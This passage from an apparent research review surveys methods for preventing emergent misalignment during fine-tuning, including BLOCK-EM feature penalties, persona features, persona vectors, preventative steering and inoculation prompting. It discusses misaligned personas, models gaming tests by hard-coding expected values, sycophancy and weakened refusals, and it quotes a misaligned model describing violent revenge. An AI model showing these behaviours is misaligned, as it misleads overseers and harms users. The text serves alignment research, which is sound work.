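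This is probably because the original model already represents the concept. Even if fine-tuning can't add more of it, later layers can learn to rely more on the existing representation. If so, hiding the concept matters more than preventing fine-tuning from adding to it. The comparison is rough, because the gradient experiment trained only two types of matrix per layer, while the activation experiment trained seven.

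Gilligan-Lee and colleagues got very different results with GRASP, a gradient filter that blocks the strongest pattern in the weight changes from an earlier round of fine-tuning. They report that it eliminated misalignment from insecure code in a 32-billion-parameter coding model while keeping 98% of the task performance. It reduced misalignment from bad medical advice about fivefold in a much smaller model.

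Nadaf took the directions he blocked from the original model's activations, and he found that this subspace overlaps the directions in which fine-tuning changes the weights barely more than chance would predict. GRASP takes its directions from the weight changes themselves. This difference can't fully explain why the results differ, because Nadaf also tried a constraint based on the weight changes of three published misaligned models, and it lowered the misalignment rate only from 22.6% to 20.9%. Another difference is that GRASP specifies what a layer reads as well as what it writes, which may make it more precise. Nobody has yet tested the two filters on the same model and data.

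Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also tested GRASP on a problem unrelated to misalignment. They fine-tuned a model on financial advice from Reddit, selected to lean politically right. The model's answers on unrelated political topics then shifted to the right. GRASP cut this shift by more than half, and the model's financial advice improved. This is closer to what an ordinary developer might face than a dataset of deliberately bad advice, since useful data can have a slant the developer didn't intend.

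### Ordinary spurious cues

*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) also studies an accidental cue. Its method, CAST, blocks selected SAE features while fine-tuning ClinicalBERT, a language model for clinical notes. Blocking features related to artifacts in the data improved both measures of predictive accuracy, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made both worse. The mortality features evidently affected the predictions, which makes them a better control than a random set. The comparison shows that the choice of concept matters, but not that a simpler cleaning of the notes would have done worse.

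In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of removing a concept from image models, using a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matches the bird. They found that linear projection and the erasure method LEACE can both leave the concept readable in a nonlinear form.

For example, suppose that after the projection, images with a water background give activations of (1, 1) or (−1, −1) equally often, and images with a land background give (1, −1) or (−1, 1) equally often. Both groups average (0, 0), so no single direction separates them. But the product of the two numbers is always 1 for water and −1 for land, and a later layer could compute something like that product. In Fel and colleagues' terms, the concept has moved from the averages into the covariance. So a developer can't conclude that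 the concept is gone just because a linear probe finds nothing after the projection.

### How BLOCK-EM finds its features

BLOCK-EM (Ustaomeroglu and Qu) also acts during fine-tuning, but it uses a behavioural test instead of human inspection and a penalty instead of the projection. It starts with the original model and a copy that ordinary fine-tuning has made misaligned. In the main experiment, the original was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, and the copy had been trained on one pass through 5,900 examples of bad financial advice. A published SAE supplied about 131,000 features for layer 20.

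The search begins by finding which features changed. Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran both models on 44 general prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and computed a shift for each feature k:

Δₖ = (average strength in the misaligned copy) − (average strength in the original)

They kept the 250 features that increased most and the 250 that decreased most. Many of these could have changed only because the copy now writes about money more often, so they then tested what each feature does.

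In this *induce-and-repair* test, they steered the original model in the direction of a feature's shift and counted how many more answers became misaligned. They also steered the misaligned copy in the opposite direction and counted how many fewer did. A feature's score is the sum of the two effects:

score = (rise in misaligned answers in the original) + (fall in misaligned answers in the copy)

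A feature that raises misalignment in the original from 0% to 10% and lowers it in the copy from 40% to 26% would score 24 points. The best 40 features from each group of 250 went on to the final step.

Features differ in how much steering they can take, so Ustaomeroglu and Qu, like Wang and colleagues before them, gave each one the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. They then ranked the features by their effects at that strength and chose the top 20, whose average score was 24 points. (For this particular set, they required every feature to pass both tests but ranked them only by how well they repaired the copy. They say that this made little difference.)

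The search runs without a human reader but takes a lot of computation. With one answer per prompt, the first round of steering requires 44,000 answers, and the final step can require about 100,000 more. A judge model has to grade them all. Developers who use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can skip the search because Ustaomeroglu and Qu published their lists of features for that model.

Automating the choice of features also makes BLOCK-EM, unlike SHIFT, unlikely to expose a cue that nobody expected. It looks only for features that control a particular behaviour, and the developer must already be able to describe that behaviour to a judge and have a model that shows it.

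### The one-sided penalty

With the features chosen, Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model. At each step they run the new model and the frozen original on the same text and compare the strengths of the 20 features. Let zₖ be a feature's strength in the new model and bₖ its strength in the original. K⁺ is the set of features that increase with misalignment, and K⁻ is the set that decrease. The penalty, averaged over the tokens of the training answers, is

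L_block = Σ over K⁺ of max(0, zₖ − bₖ)² + Σ over K⁻ of max(0, bₖ − zₖ)²

and the model minimizes

L_total = L_fine-tuning + λ L_block

where the weight λ sets how strongly the penalty counts. If a feature in K⁺ had a strength of 1.0 in the original model and now has 1.5, it adds 0.25 to the penalty. If it has fallen to 0.6, it adds nothing. The penalty is one-sided in this sense: it opposes only the changes that go with misalignment.

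The values of λ are large, from 1,000 to 100,000, because the shifts in feature strength are small. Ustaomeroglu and Qu treated a feature as especially promising if its average strength had changed by as little as 0.042. A feature that rises by 0.04 on every token adds 0.0016 to L_block, which adds 1.6 to the total loss at a λ of 1,000 and 160 at 100,000.

### Results on bad financial advice

The test set contained 29 prompts that were not used to choose the features. Two judge models graded the answers, and one of them had also graded the steering tests. The original model gave no misaligned answers, and ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate to 40%. With λ at 1,000, the misalignment rate was 21%, with almost no increase in incoherent answers. With λ at 100,000, it was 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were incoherent.

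Incoherent answers can't count as misaligned, so some of that last improvement may not be real. But even if all the incoherent answers had been misaligned, the rate would have been only about 15%. The model also still learned its task, which was to give bad financial advice. It did so about as often at λ = 1,000 as without the penalty, and still did so often at much higher values.

Freezing the later layers gave a better result. The penalty applies at layer 20, so its gradient reaches only the first 20 layers, while layers 21 to 32 are trained on the fine-tuning loss alone. Those later layers could learn to produce misaligned answers from whatever the penalty doesn't remove. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained only the first 20 layers, misalignment fell from 38% to 3%, incoherence stayed close to its original level even at a λ of 50,000, and the model learned the financial task just as well.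 This seems like an easy improvement for a developer who already has the features, since it also leaves fewer weights to train.

These figures come from a single epoch, and misalignment returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer. They repeated the procedure on two other models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, each with its own SAE and features. In both, misalignment fell substantially without a large loss in performance on the trained task, so the result is less likely to depend on one SAE that happened to work well.

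### Transfer to other subjects

To see whether developers could avoid training a misaligned copy and repeating the search for each new dataset, Ustaomeroglu and Qu reused the 20 features from financial advice, unchanged, while fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, careers, education and cars, and on code with security holes. With λ at 13,000, misalignment fell by an average of 93% across the six domains. Incoherence rose by 2.72 percentage points, and in-domain performance fell by 4.14% relative to ordinary fine-tuning. Features found with health advice also worked on financial advice.

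This is probably the most useful result in the paper, and it isn't what we would have expected from some other experiments. Li and colleagues found that the misalignment directions for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated in one model. Drake and Eberstadt compared persona directions for four kinds of training data, after correcting for activations varying much more along some directions than others. The cosine similarity was 0.27 for code and medical advice and no more than 0.12 for any other pair. When they ablated the code direction from a model trained on medical advice, the model remained misaligned.

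Nadaf, on the other hand, found that his subspaces for code, medicine, finance and extreme sports overlapped by 51% on average, where random subspaces would overlap by less than 0.1%. The activations of three separately trained misaligned models had also shifted in nearly the same direction. He built his subspaces by changing only the description of the speaker, so they may contain less of each subject than directions taken from misaligned answers do.

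The choice of 20 features may help for a similar reason. A single direction averaged over answers mixes what all misaligned behaviour has in common with the vocabulary and style of one dataset. BLOCK-EM picks features by how they affect answers to general prompts unrelated to finance, so it should favour the features common to misaligned behaviour. That would explain why features from one kind of advice work on another. This explanation is a guess, because the studies used different models as well as different methods.

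### Whether the chosen features matter

Penalizing 20 randomly chosen SAE features didn't reduce misalignment. Like the random features in the SHIFT experiment, these are a fairly weak control, since most of the 20 were probably inactive.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also tried a harder control, penalizing the 20 features that shifted most during ordinary fine-tuning, without any steering tests. These features gave the penalty large changes to oppose, but penalizing them reduced misalignment only partly, and much less than penalizing the features that had passed the steering tests. The steering tests therefore seem worth the extra work.

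Another experiment kept the same 20 features but shuffled their signs, so that for some features the penalty opposed the wrong direction of change. This weakened the effect considerably, so not just any restriction on these features is enough, and the penalty doesn't work just by keeping the model close to its original state. Some effect remained, which is unsurprising because a random shuffle leaves some signs correct. Using only the features that increase, or only those that decrease, was also worse than using both.

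No single feature was responsible for the misalignment. As Ustaomeroglu and Qu raised the number of penalized features from 1 to 20, misalignment fell gradually and then dropped sharply at about 13. Penalizing only the three features added between 10 and 13 did little. Misalignment apparently has several routes through layer 20, and the penalty has to cover most of them to work well. This fits Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that many features can steer a model towards misalignment.

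In comparisons of 15 feature sets, larger sets generally reduced misalignment further but made the model worse at its task, and using a large set with a high λ could make training unstable. One set of 42 features seemed to avoid this trade-off. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report that it reduced misalignment more than the original 20 did and raised in-domain performance. But they give the reduction as 95.10%, 97% and 97.71% in different places, and the rise in performance as both 24.65% and 40.37%, so it's safer to rely on the main result.

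Moving the penalty to the last layer made it much less effective. The SAE for that layer came from a slightly different version of the model, which may account for part of the drop. Another plausible reason is that the model has already turned a general tendency into particular words by the last layer, leaving no compact concept to block.

### A hard projection and a one-sided penalty compared

Suppose an unwanted concept has a strength of 1.0 in the original model. The table shows how each method treats it at three points in fine-tuning.

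| Strength in the model being trained | Strength the next layer receives under a projection | Penalty, before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The projection always deletes the whole concept, including the part that was there before fine-tuning, while the penalty opposes only the concept's growth during fine-tuning. With the penalty, the model can keep using the concept for any legitimate purpose it already served. This partly answers the objection by Gilligan-Lee and colleagues that ablation deletes useful information along with the spurious correlation.

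But unlike the projection, the penalty lets later layers learn to rely more on a concept, because they still receive it at its original strength. In the professor–nurse problem, for example, the original model already represents gender, so a classifier can learn to use it while L_block stays at zero. The penalty suits emergent misalignment better because fine-tuning strengthens the relevant features. Freezing the later layers partly addresses the penalty's weakness, since those layers can't then learn a new use for the concept.

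The two methods also differ in what remains after training. A developer removes the projection before using the model, and nothing during training has limited how much of the concept the earlier layers produce. The penalty acts on the activations the model actually computes, so its effect is in the weights. However, that effect covers only the listed features and the kind of text in the training set, and a finite λ lets the model exceed the limit if doing so lowers the fine-tuning loss enough.

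Nadaf's projection caused a total loss of the trained behaviour, while BLOCK-EM's penalty caused a loss of about 4%. The choice between a projection and a penalty may not explain this gap, because the experiments differed in other ways. Nadaf removed a whole subspace at several layers, while BLOCK-EM restricted 20 features at one layer, and the two experiments measured task performance differently. Drake and Eberstadt's single-direction projection was far less destructive than Nadaf's, and restricting larger sets of features in BLOCK-EM also hurt task performance. How much of the model's activity a method restricts may therefore matter more than how strictly it does so. A fair test would apply both methods to the same features in the same model.

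Fel and colleagues propose penalizing the model's reliance on a concept instead of the concept itself. They compare this to screening job applications, where a model may recognize an applicant's gender as long as gender doesn't affect the score. In the simplest case, the score is w·z, where z is the activation and w is a vector of weights. Removing a concept with direction v from z changes the score by (w·v)(v·z), and the penalty is the average of this change squared. The model can bring the penalty to zero by making w perpendicular to v, without altering z.

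This kind of penalty suits the professor–nurse problem better than BLOCK-EM's because it addresses the use of a concept the model already has. On the version of Waterbirds with a perfectly misleading background, Fel and colleagues report worst-group accuracy as high as the setup allows. They also reached this ceiling on chest X-rays, again with misleading training data, using an SAE to identify spurious concepts automatically. In language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, penalizing reliance on sycophancy while training on human-style preferences made the models less sycophantic and preserved their general abilities. A newly fitted linear probe could still detect the concept afterwards, which would be expected if training had changed how the models used sycophancy but not whether they could recognize it.

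## Steering with persona directions during and after fine-tuning

CAFT and BLOCK-EM limit how a model can use an unwanted concept while it learns. With steering, a developer can instead subtract the concept whenever the finished model runs or, less obviously, add it during fine-tuning.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues found their toxic persona feature by comparing GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, a method they call model diffing. They ran both versions on their 44 test questions, averaged the strength of each SAE feature, and ranked the features by how much that average rose after fine-tuning. The ranking combined nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously bad advice and one on insecure code. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features, took the 40 that caused the most misalignment, and tuned the steering strength for each. This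 left ten features. BLOCK-EM uses much the same search.

Six of the ten were at least loosely related to sarcasm. One responds to long passages of sarcastically bad advice. The toxic persona feature also responds to "jailbreaks", prompts that try to get around a model's safety training, especially those that ask the model to play a character without rules. Its peak strength separated these from harmless prompts with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

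Different features caused different kinds of harm. Steering towards the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it less accurate, while steering towards a sarcasm feature caused factual errors. Each fine-tuned model showed a mixture of harms that matched no single feature, so subtracting one feature probably won't undo everything fine-tuning did.

Subtracting the toxic persona feature reduced misalignment by varying amounts in models that had already been fine-tuned. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the same research, the subtraction almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

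These features might also help detect misalignment without a behavioural test. Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning examples, without the test questions, and the toxic persona feature and the three main sarcasm features all ranked in the top 75. The toxic persona feature also grew noticeably stronger when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the misalignment score was still zero. But the researchers already knew which features mattered. Someone who didn't would have to pick them out of a long list, possibly without a behavioural test to confirm the choice.

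### Retraining on good examples

Wang and colleagues also tried the much simpler remedy of fine-tuning the insecure-code model further on good data. About 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Correct health advice worked almost as well, reducing the score to 0.5% after the same number of training steps.

This baseline doesn't use interpretability and requires very few resources. It needs no SAE, no access to activations and no steering when the model is in use. For the insecure-code model, it seems to work at least as well as subtracting the toxic persona.

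Secure code contradicts both the narrow habit and the broad one, so it teaches the model to stop writing insecure code. Good health advice is disambiguating data in the strict sense, because a malicious character would give bad health advice, while a model that had learned only to write insecure code would not. As expected, the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code.

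The cure was incomplete in both cases. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours hadn't returned to their original level after 180 steps, and with health advice the toxic persona feature weakened but stayed above its starting strength. Rao and colleagues' experiment is another reason for caution, because a quick cure there turned out to depend largely on the length of the good answers.

### Restoring the assistant

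Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens some features. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), Tom Dupré la Tour tested whether strengthening the 1,000 features that had weakened most would repair the misaligned models. Many of the ten that worked best respond to advice, explanations or the answers in question-and-answer text.

The feature that had weakened most was also the best at repairing the models. It activates most strongly on the marker that opens each assistant turn, so Dupré la Tour called it the "assistant persona" feature. Steering towards it reduced misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models. The other repairing features all made the answers less coherent.

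Many of the features that worked best for repair caused little misalignment when he subtracted them from the original model. He concluded that they protect against misalignment, while the toxic persona drives it. This may be why restoring one assistant feature worked so well. If many characters can produce bad behaviour, suppressing one leaves the others, but strengthening the normal assistant could displace them all. BLOCK-EM's results fit this idea, since its penalty worked best when it covered both features that weaken and features that strengthen.

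The post gives no figures for in-domain performance, so the steered models may also have stopped giving the bad advice they had learned. The feature also affects style. GPT-5 described answers steered towards it as clear, neutral and practical, and answers steered away from it as creative and whimsical. Anyone who applied it constantly would want to check that the model could still write stories well.

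### Replications in open models

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, found similar features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after fine-tuning both on bad medical advice. They measured how fine-tuning changed the activations just before the model begins its answer, then looked for the SAE features whose directions were closest to that change. Some of these responded to fictional villains, psychological manipulation or sarcasm. Setting ten such features to zero at one layer significantly reduced misalignment in each model, though it didn't eliminate it, and the answers stayed coherent. In the Llama model, the features had also strengthened a surprising amount after training on good medical advice, so a rise in a "villain" feature doesn't by itself prove that something has gone wrong.

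*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) extended the test to four models and to bad medical, legal and security advice. The researchers compared each misaligned model with one trained on good advice about the same subject, to cancel out changes due only to the subject. They took the features that had changed most and picked 25 to 39 per model whose descriptions seemed relevant. About a fifth of these caused misalignment when used for steering. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

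They also steered three of the models with 50 random features, drawn from the same pool of features that had changed most. Even at the most effective steering strength, these caused misalignment in at most 0.2% of answers on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features chosen by their descriptions. This is a stricter control than drawing random features from the whole dictionary. How much a feature had changed didn't predict its effect, so reading the descriptions evidently helped.

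As in GPT-4o, strengthening features that fine-tuning had suppressed could repair the models. The table shows examples for the models trained on bad medical advice.

| Model | Feature strengthened | Misaligned before (%) | Misaligned after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | The assistant's role | 22.9 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Warnings about safety and consent | 20.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Polite expressions of uncertainty | 27.5 | 1.3 |

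These results probably overstate the effect a little. Each rate comes from 240 answers to the same eight questions, so 1.3% is three answers, and these features are the most successful of the many that Vetter and colleagues tried. Misalignment from security advice was harder to remove. The features that were best at causing misalignment also did not reliably remove it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, the strongest one failed to repair the models across all three subjects.

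To learn what these features represent, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the ones that activated them most. Many were about villains, domination or abuse. Fine-tuning on lightly edited versions of these documents mostly made the models incoherent. But when the models were fine-tuned on question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same material, up to 11% of their answers were misaligned. One interpretation they offer is that the models learned this kind of character in pretraining, and fine-tuning attaches it to the assistant's role.

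### Persona vectors

An SAE isn't necessary for finding a persona direction if the developer can name the trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* in 2025 for traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, describe the procedure:

1. Write instructions that tell the model to show the trait ("evil") and instructions that tell it to do the opposite ("helpful", for example).
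2. Have the model answer the same kinds of questions under both, and use a judge model to discard answers that don't follow the instruction.
3. Record the activations at each layer and average them over all the tokens of the answers, separately for the two sets.
4. Subtract one average from the other.

For a given layer, the persona vector is

v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation with its opposite)

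If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1.5), v would be (2, −0.5). Unlike the directions in earlier examples, v isn't scaled to length 1, so its length is the distance between the averages for the two sets of answers. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which uses the method as a baseline, averages the vectors from five pairs of instructions.

The vector may include more than the trait, because evil answers also differ from helpful ones in vocabulary and subject matter. Nadaf avoided this problem by using identical answers.

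Once developers have the vector, they can measure how far a model's activations lie along it, or subtract a multiple of it from them while the model answers. This subtraction doesn't change the weights, so the model still has the trait, and developers have to keep steering for as long as the model is in use.

### Adding the trait during training

Preventative steering uses the same vector with the opposite sign:

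1. Compute v from the original model, and choose a layer and a coefficient α.
2. During fine-tuning, add the vector at every token, so that the later layers receive h + αv in place of h.
3. Calculate the loss and update the weights as usual, leaving v fixed.
4. After training, stop adding the vector.

Researchers usually steer Qwen2.5-7B at layer 20 of 28. According to *Inoculation Adapters*, the steering coefficients in the original work ranged from 1 to 5.

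Fine-tuning changes the weights only in ways that reduce the loss. If the training answers are evil, a model can predict them better by becoming more evil. But if the persona vector has already made the model's activations evil, changing the weights to do the same reduces the loss very little. When the developer removes the vector after training, the trait should disappear too, because the weights never learned to produce it.

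A model with a single number shows how this works. Let w be the amount of evil that the weights produce, starting at 0, and suppose the training answers are easiest to predict when the later layers receive 3. With steering, they receive w + α, and the loss is

L = ½(w + α − 3)²

The gradient with respect to w is w + α − 3, and w starts at 0. Without steering (α = 0), the gradient starts at −3, so gradient descent raises w to 3. With α = 3, the gradient is zero from the start and w doesn't change. With α = 5, the gradient starts at +2, so training lowers w to −2, which makes the model less evil than it was before training.

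| Method | Later layers receive at the start | Loss at the start | w after training | Strength in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0 | 4.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, subtracting 3 in use | 0 | 4.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Preventative steering, α = 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Preventative steering, α = 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preventative steering, α = 5 | 5 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Projecting the concept out | 0 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |

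Projection and steering with α = 3 leave w at 0 for different reasons. Under projection, as in CAFT, the later layers receive 0 whatever w is, so changing w can't reduce the loss. The loss stays at 4.5, and training would push a real network to reduce it some other way, which may be the narrow rule the developer wants or another route to the same bad behaviour. Steering supplies the concept, so the loss is already zero and there is nothing left to learn. With narrowly bad data, steering is meant to supply the broad trait so that the model learns only what Chen and Arditi, in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025), call the surface-level task.

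Steering also preserves differences in a concept's strength between tokens because it adds the same amount to each, whereas projection removes those differences. However, steering adds the trait even where the training text has none, and the optimizer will tend to counteract the addition there.

### How well it works

Chen and colleagues evaluated the method by fine-tuning models, mainly Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on answers that moderately or strongly show a trait. Each model then answered each of 20 questions ten times, and a judge scored every answer for the trait from 0 to 100. They tested general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and favoured preventative steering over steering during use because it preserved MMLU accuracy better.

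Grant and colleagues reran the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B with Chen and colleagues' data and most of their settings. Fine-tuning on moderately evil answers raised the model's evil score to 34.3 without steering and only 1.3 with preventative steering at a coefficient of 2. Intensely evil answers required stronger steering to keep the score low. The score was 91.7 without steering, 63.3 at a coefficient of 1, about 33 at 2 and 2.8 at 9.

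The choice of vector mattered. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place, and a sycophancy vector left 95%. This suggests that the method does more than teach the model to be evil when its activations contain something unusual, since any vector should then have worked. But some of the effect does depend on context, because most of the remaining evil behavior disappeared when the system prompt differed from the one used in training.

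Steering also removed a trait the model already had. Grant and colleagues first made a model intensely evil, then continued training it on the same kind of data. The model finished 61 points less evil with preventative steering than without it. This matches the α = 5 row of the table, where training pushes the concept below its starting level.

### Is the simple explanation right?

Grant and colleagues directly measured whether training pushed the model toward evil by comparing the evil vector with the direction in which gradient descent would move the activations. Without steering, the cosine similarity was 0.012, so training on evil answers was strengthening the trait. Steering with a coefficient of 2 changed it to −0.021, which means training was weakening the trait. These numbers are small because an activation has thousands of dimensions. After training, the steered model's own activations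 were further from evil than the original model's.

With the intensely evil answers, protection kept improving well above the coefficient that made the training data easiest to predict, which should have been the best one according to the one-number example. That coefficient was 0.75, and above about 1 the vector made the answers harder to predict than using no vector. Yet the model still became very evil at a coefficient of 1. Fine-tuning can apparently also teach the trait through other directions, and a large coefficient seems to compensate by pushing the model past neutral.

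In another experiment that supports this, Grant and colleagues removed the part of the gradient along the evil vector at every layer, without adding the vector to the activations. After one epoch the model was still about as evil (89.6, against 90.0), much as Nadaf found when he filtered gradients. When they reversed that part so that it always pushed against evil, the score was 0.5. Reversing it for longer than an epoch made the model incoherent, so this isn't a practical remedy. Removing the same part of the gradient during preventative steering only weakened the protection, raising the score from 23.6 to 43.2, so the push against evil is only part of the explanation.

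Steering during fine-tuning can interfere with learning in general at the coefficients that best suppress an unwanted trait, even if MMLU scores hardly change. Grant and colleagues rewrote the evil answers in capital letters, giving the model a harmless habit to learn alongside the trait. Ordinary fine-tuning produced 99.4% capitals and an evil score of 91.9. Steering with a coefficient of 2 lowered the evil score to 37.5, but it also lowered capitals to 50.8%. Coefficients of 3 or more blocked nearly all the evil and most of the capitalization.

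Steering also works better for some traits than others. On Qwen2.5-7B, steering against hallucination lowered the score only from 99.3 to 86.0. Choosing the wrong trait can leave a model almost unprotected. The sycophancy vector did little against evil even at a coefficient of 5, though the evil vector gave some protection against sycophancy. Grant and colleagues could predict this from the gradients before training. This check takes little compute but isn't dependable, because the hallucination vector passed it and still gave little protection.

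### Side effects and steering at use

MMLU doesn't measure which requests a model will comply with. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, with preventative steering at coefficients up to 3. MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points across coefficients, and the answers remained coherent. The paper also measured how often the models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set.

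| Trait and model | Trait score with steering | Harmful requests answered, no steering (%) | Harmful requests answered, steering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6 | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3 | 72.3 | 4.4 |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0 | 91.2 | 6.3 |
| Sycophancy, Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9 | 8.2 | 11.9 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8 | 20 | 14 |
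| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4 | 48 | 48 |

Without steering, the trait scores were between 89 and 100. The hallucination vector did little to stop hallucination but restored much of the models' willingness to refuse. Tang and colleagues suggest that training on hallucinated answers had weakened refusal and that steering counteracted this. The side effect is welcome here, but it shows that the vector encodes more than hallucination. With sycophancy, the changes were smaller and the safety tests gave conflicting results. On the larger Qwen model, for example, compliance with unsafe prompts from another test, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences may be noise.

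Tang and colleagues also tried subtracting the vectors at inference. This brought every trait score below 6, usually with coherent answers, although coherence in the Llama model fell to 40% when they steered against hallucination. They subtracted the vectors from the original models, which already scored only 4 to 34, so the low scores don't show that this method works better than preventative steering. They also didn't measure MMLU here, so the experiment can't confirm Chen and colleagues' reason for preferring to steer during training. A fairer test would subtract the vector from the fine-tuned models, choose a strength that gives the same trait score as preventative steering, and then compare general ability, refusals and performance on the task the models were supposed to learn.

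## Direct comparisons with methods that do not look inside the model

A random vector is a useful control for a steering experiment, but no developer would use one as a remedy. The realistic alternatives to interpretability methods are a KL penalty, inoculation prompting, early stopping and a small amount of added safety data, none of which requires an SAE or a direction in activation space. Kaczér and colleagues have compared several of these alternatives with interpretability methods, as have Ustaomeroglu and Qu, and the two groups recommend different remedies.

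### The KL penalty

With a KL penalty, the model being fine-tuned minimizes

L = L_fine-tuning + λ D_KL(θ, θ₀)

where θ stands for its current weights and θ₀ for those of the original model. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' predictions differ. It is zero if both give every possible next token the same probability, and it grows as they move apart. Kaczér and colleagues calculate it on the fine-tuning examples themselves. With LoRA, a developer can recover the original model's predictions by switching off the added matrices, so the penalty needs an extra forward pass but very little extra memory.

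The penalty applies to useful changes as well as harmful ones. Suppose the training data gives a familiar symbol a new meaning, so that the original model gives the correct answer a probability of 1 in 10,000. Ordinary fine-tuning would push that probability towards 100%. If λ is 0.1 and both loss terms are averaged over the same tokens, the total loss is lowest when the probability is about 90%. If λ is 1, the loss is lowest at 50% or less, depending on which model's probabilities weight the average within the penalty. So a model should still be able to learn an unfamiliar task if the penalty is weak, but a strong penalty will keep it closer to its old answer.

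### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts rather than the loss. The developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to every training prompt, leaves the answers unchanged, and removes the request after training. If the request already makes a bad answer likely, fitting that answer requires less change to the model's default behaviour. Preventative steering applies the same idea but uses a vector during training instead of a written request.

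Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this on four kinds of flawed data, including reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. They fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on Python problems where every answer hard-coded the value that would pass the one test shown in the prompt. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the finished model solved more problems correctly than before fine-tuning. They think it still learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the hard-coded answers. Irrelevant instructions, such as one not to write C#, worked much less well, so the benefit doesn't come just from using different prompts in training and in use.

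Another experiment used restaurant reviews with the same "ambiance" cue that Africa and Mani later studied. In the training set, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a sentiment score of 3 or 4, and the rest had 0, 1 or 2. The test set reversed this relationship. Wichers and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with an instruction to give reviews about ambiance a higher score. The best of their six wordings recovered most of the accuracy lost to the cue, and the worst still did much better than unmodified training with a warning added at test time. Instructions that named the wrong concept, such as food or shoe size, did much worse.

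This experiment is the closest of the four to the professor–nurse problem, and its remedy used neither disambiguating labels nor access to the network's internals. The task is easier than the professor–nurse problem in one way, because the model still had to read the review to choose between a 3 and a 4. The prompts also listed the concepts each review mentioned, which made the cue obvious. But Wichers and colleagues removed those lists in a second version, where the cue was food, and inoculation again did significantly better than their baselines.

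Inoculation depends on knowing the unwanted behaviour in advance and on finding a prompt that works. In an experiment on sycophancy, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was much more effective than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt that brings out the most bad behaviour before fine-tuning. In four of their five test cases, the amount of bad behaviour a prompt brought out correlated with the protection it gave, with coefficients from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, the Qwen model in the hacking experiment never hacked when asked to, yet inoculation worked well on it. This result is hard to reconcile with the explanation that the prompt works by making the bad answers likely from the start. This Qwen model had no instruction training and may have learned to follow the request during fine-tuning.

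A developer who only suspects a problem can also use inoculation fairly safely. When Wichers and colleagues applied it to clean data, the models learned their tasks about as well as they did without it, though one of the two models they checked became worse at following instructions in general.

Tan and colleagues published the same idea at the same time and tested it on emergent misalignment. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, inoculation reduced this misalignment from about 20% to about 3% in GPT-4.1-mini. Wichers and colleagues note that this study didn't measure whether the models could still learn new capabilities. They measured this in their own experiments, with at least five training runs each, but the only alternative they tested was the warning at test time.

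### Early stopping

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment mostly comes from training for too long. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, saved copies of the open models during training, and tested each copy for insecure code and misalignment. In their misalignment test, a model completes 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 described ending the friendship when it had been trained on secure code, but hunting the person down with a gun when it had been trained on insecure code.

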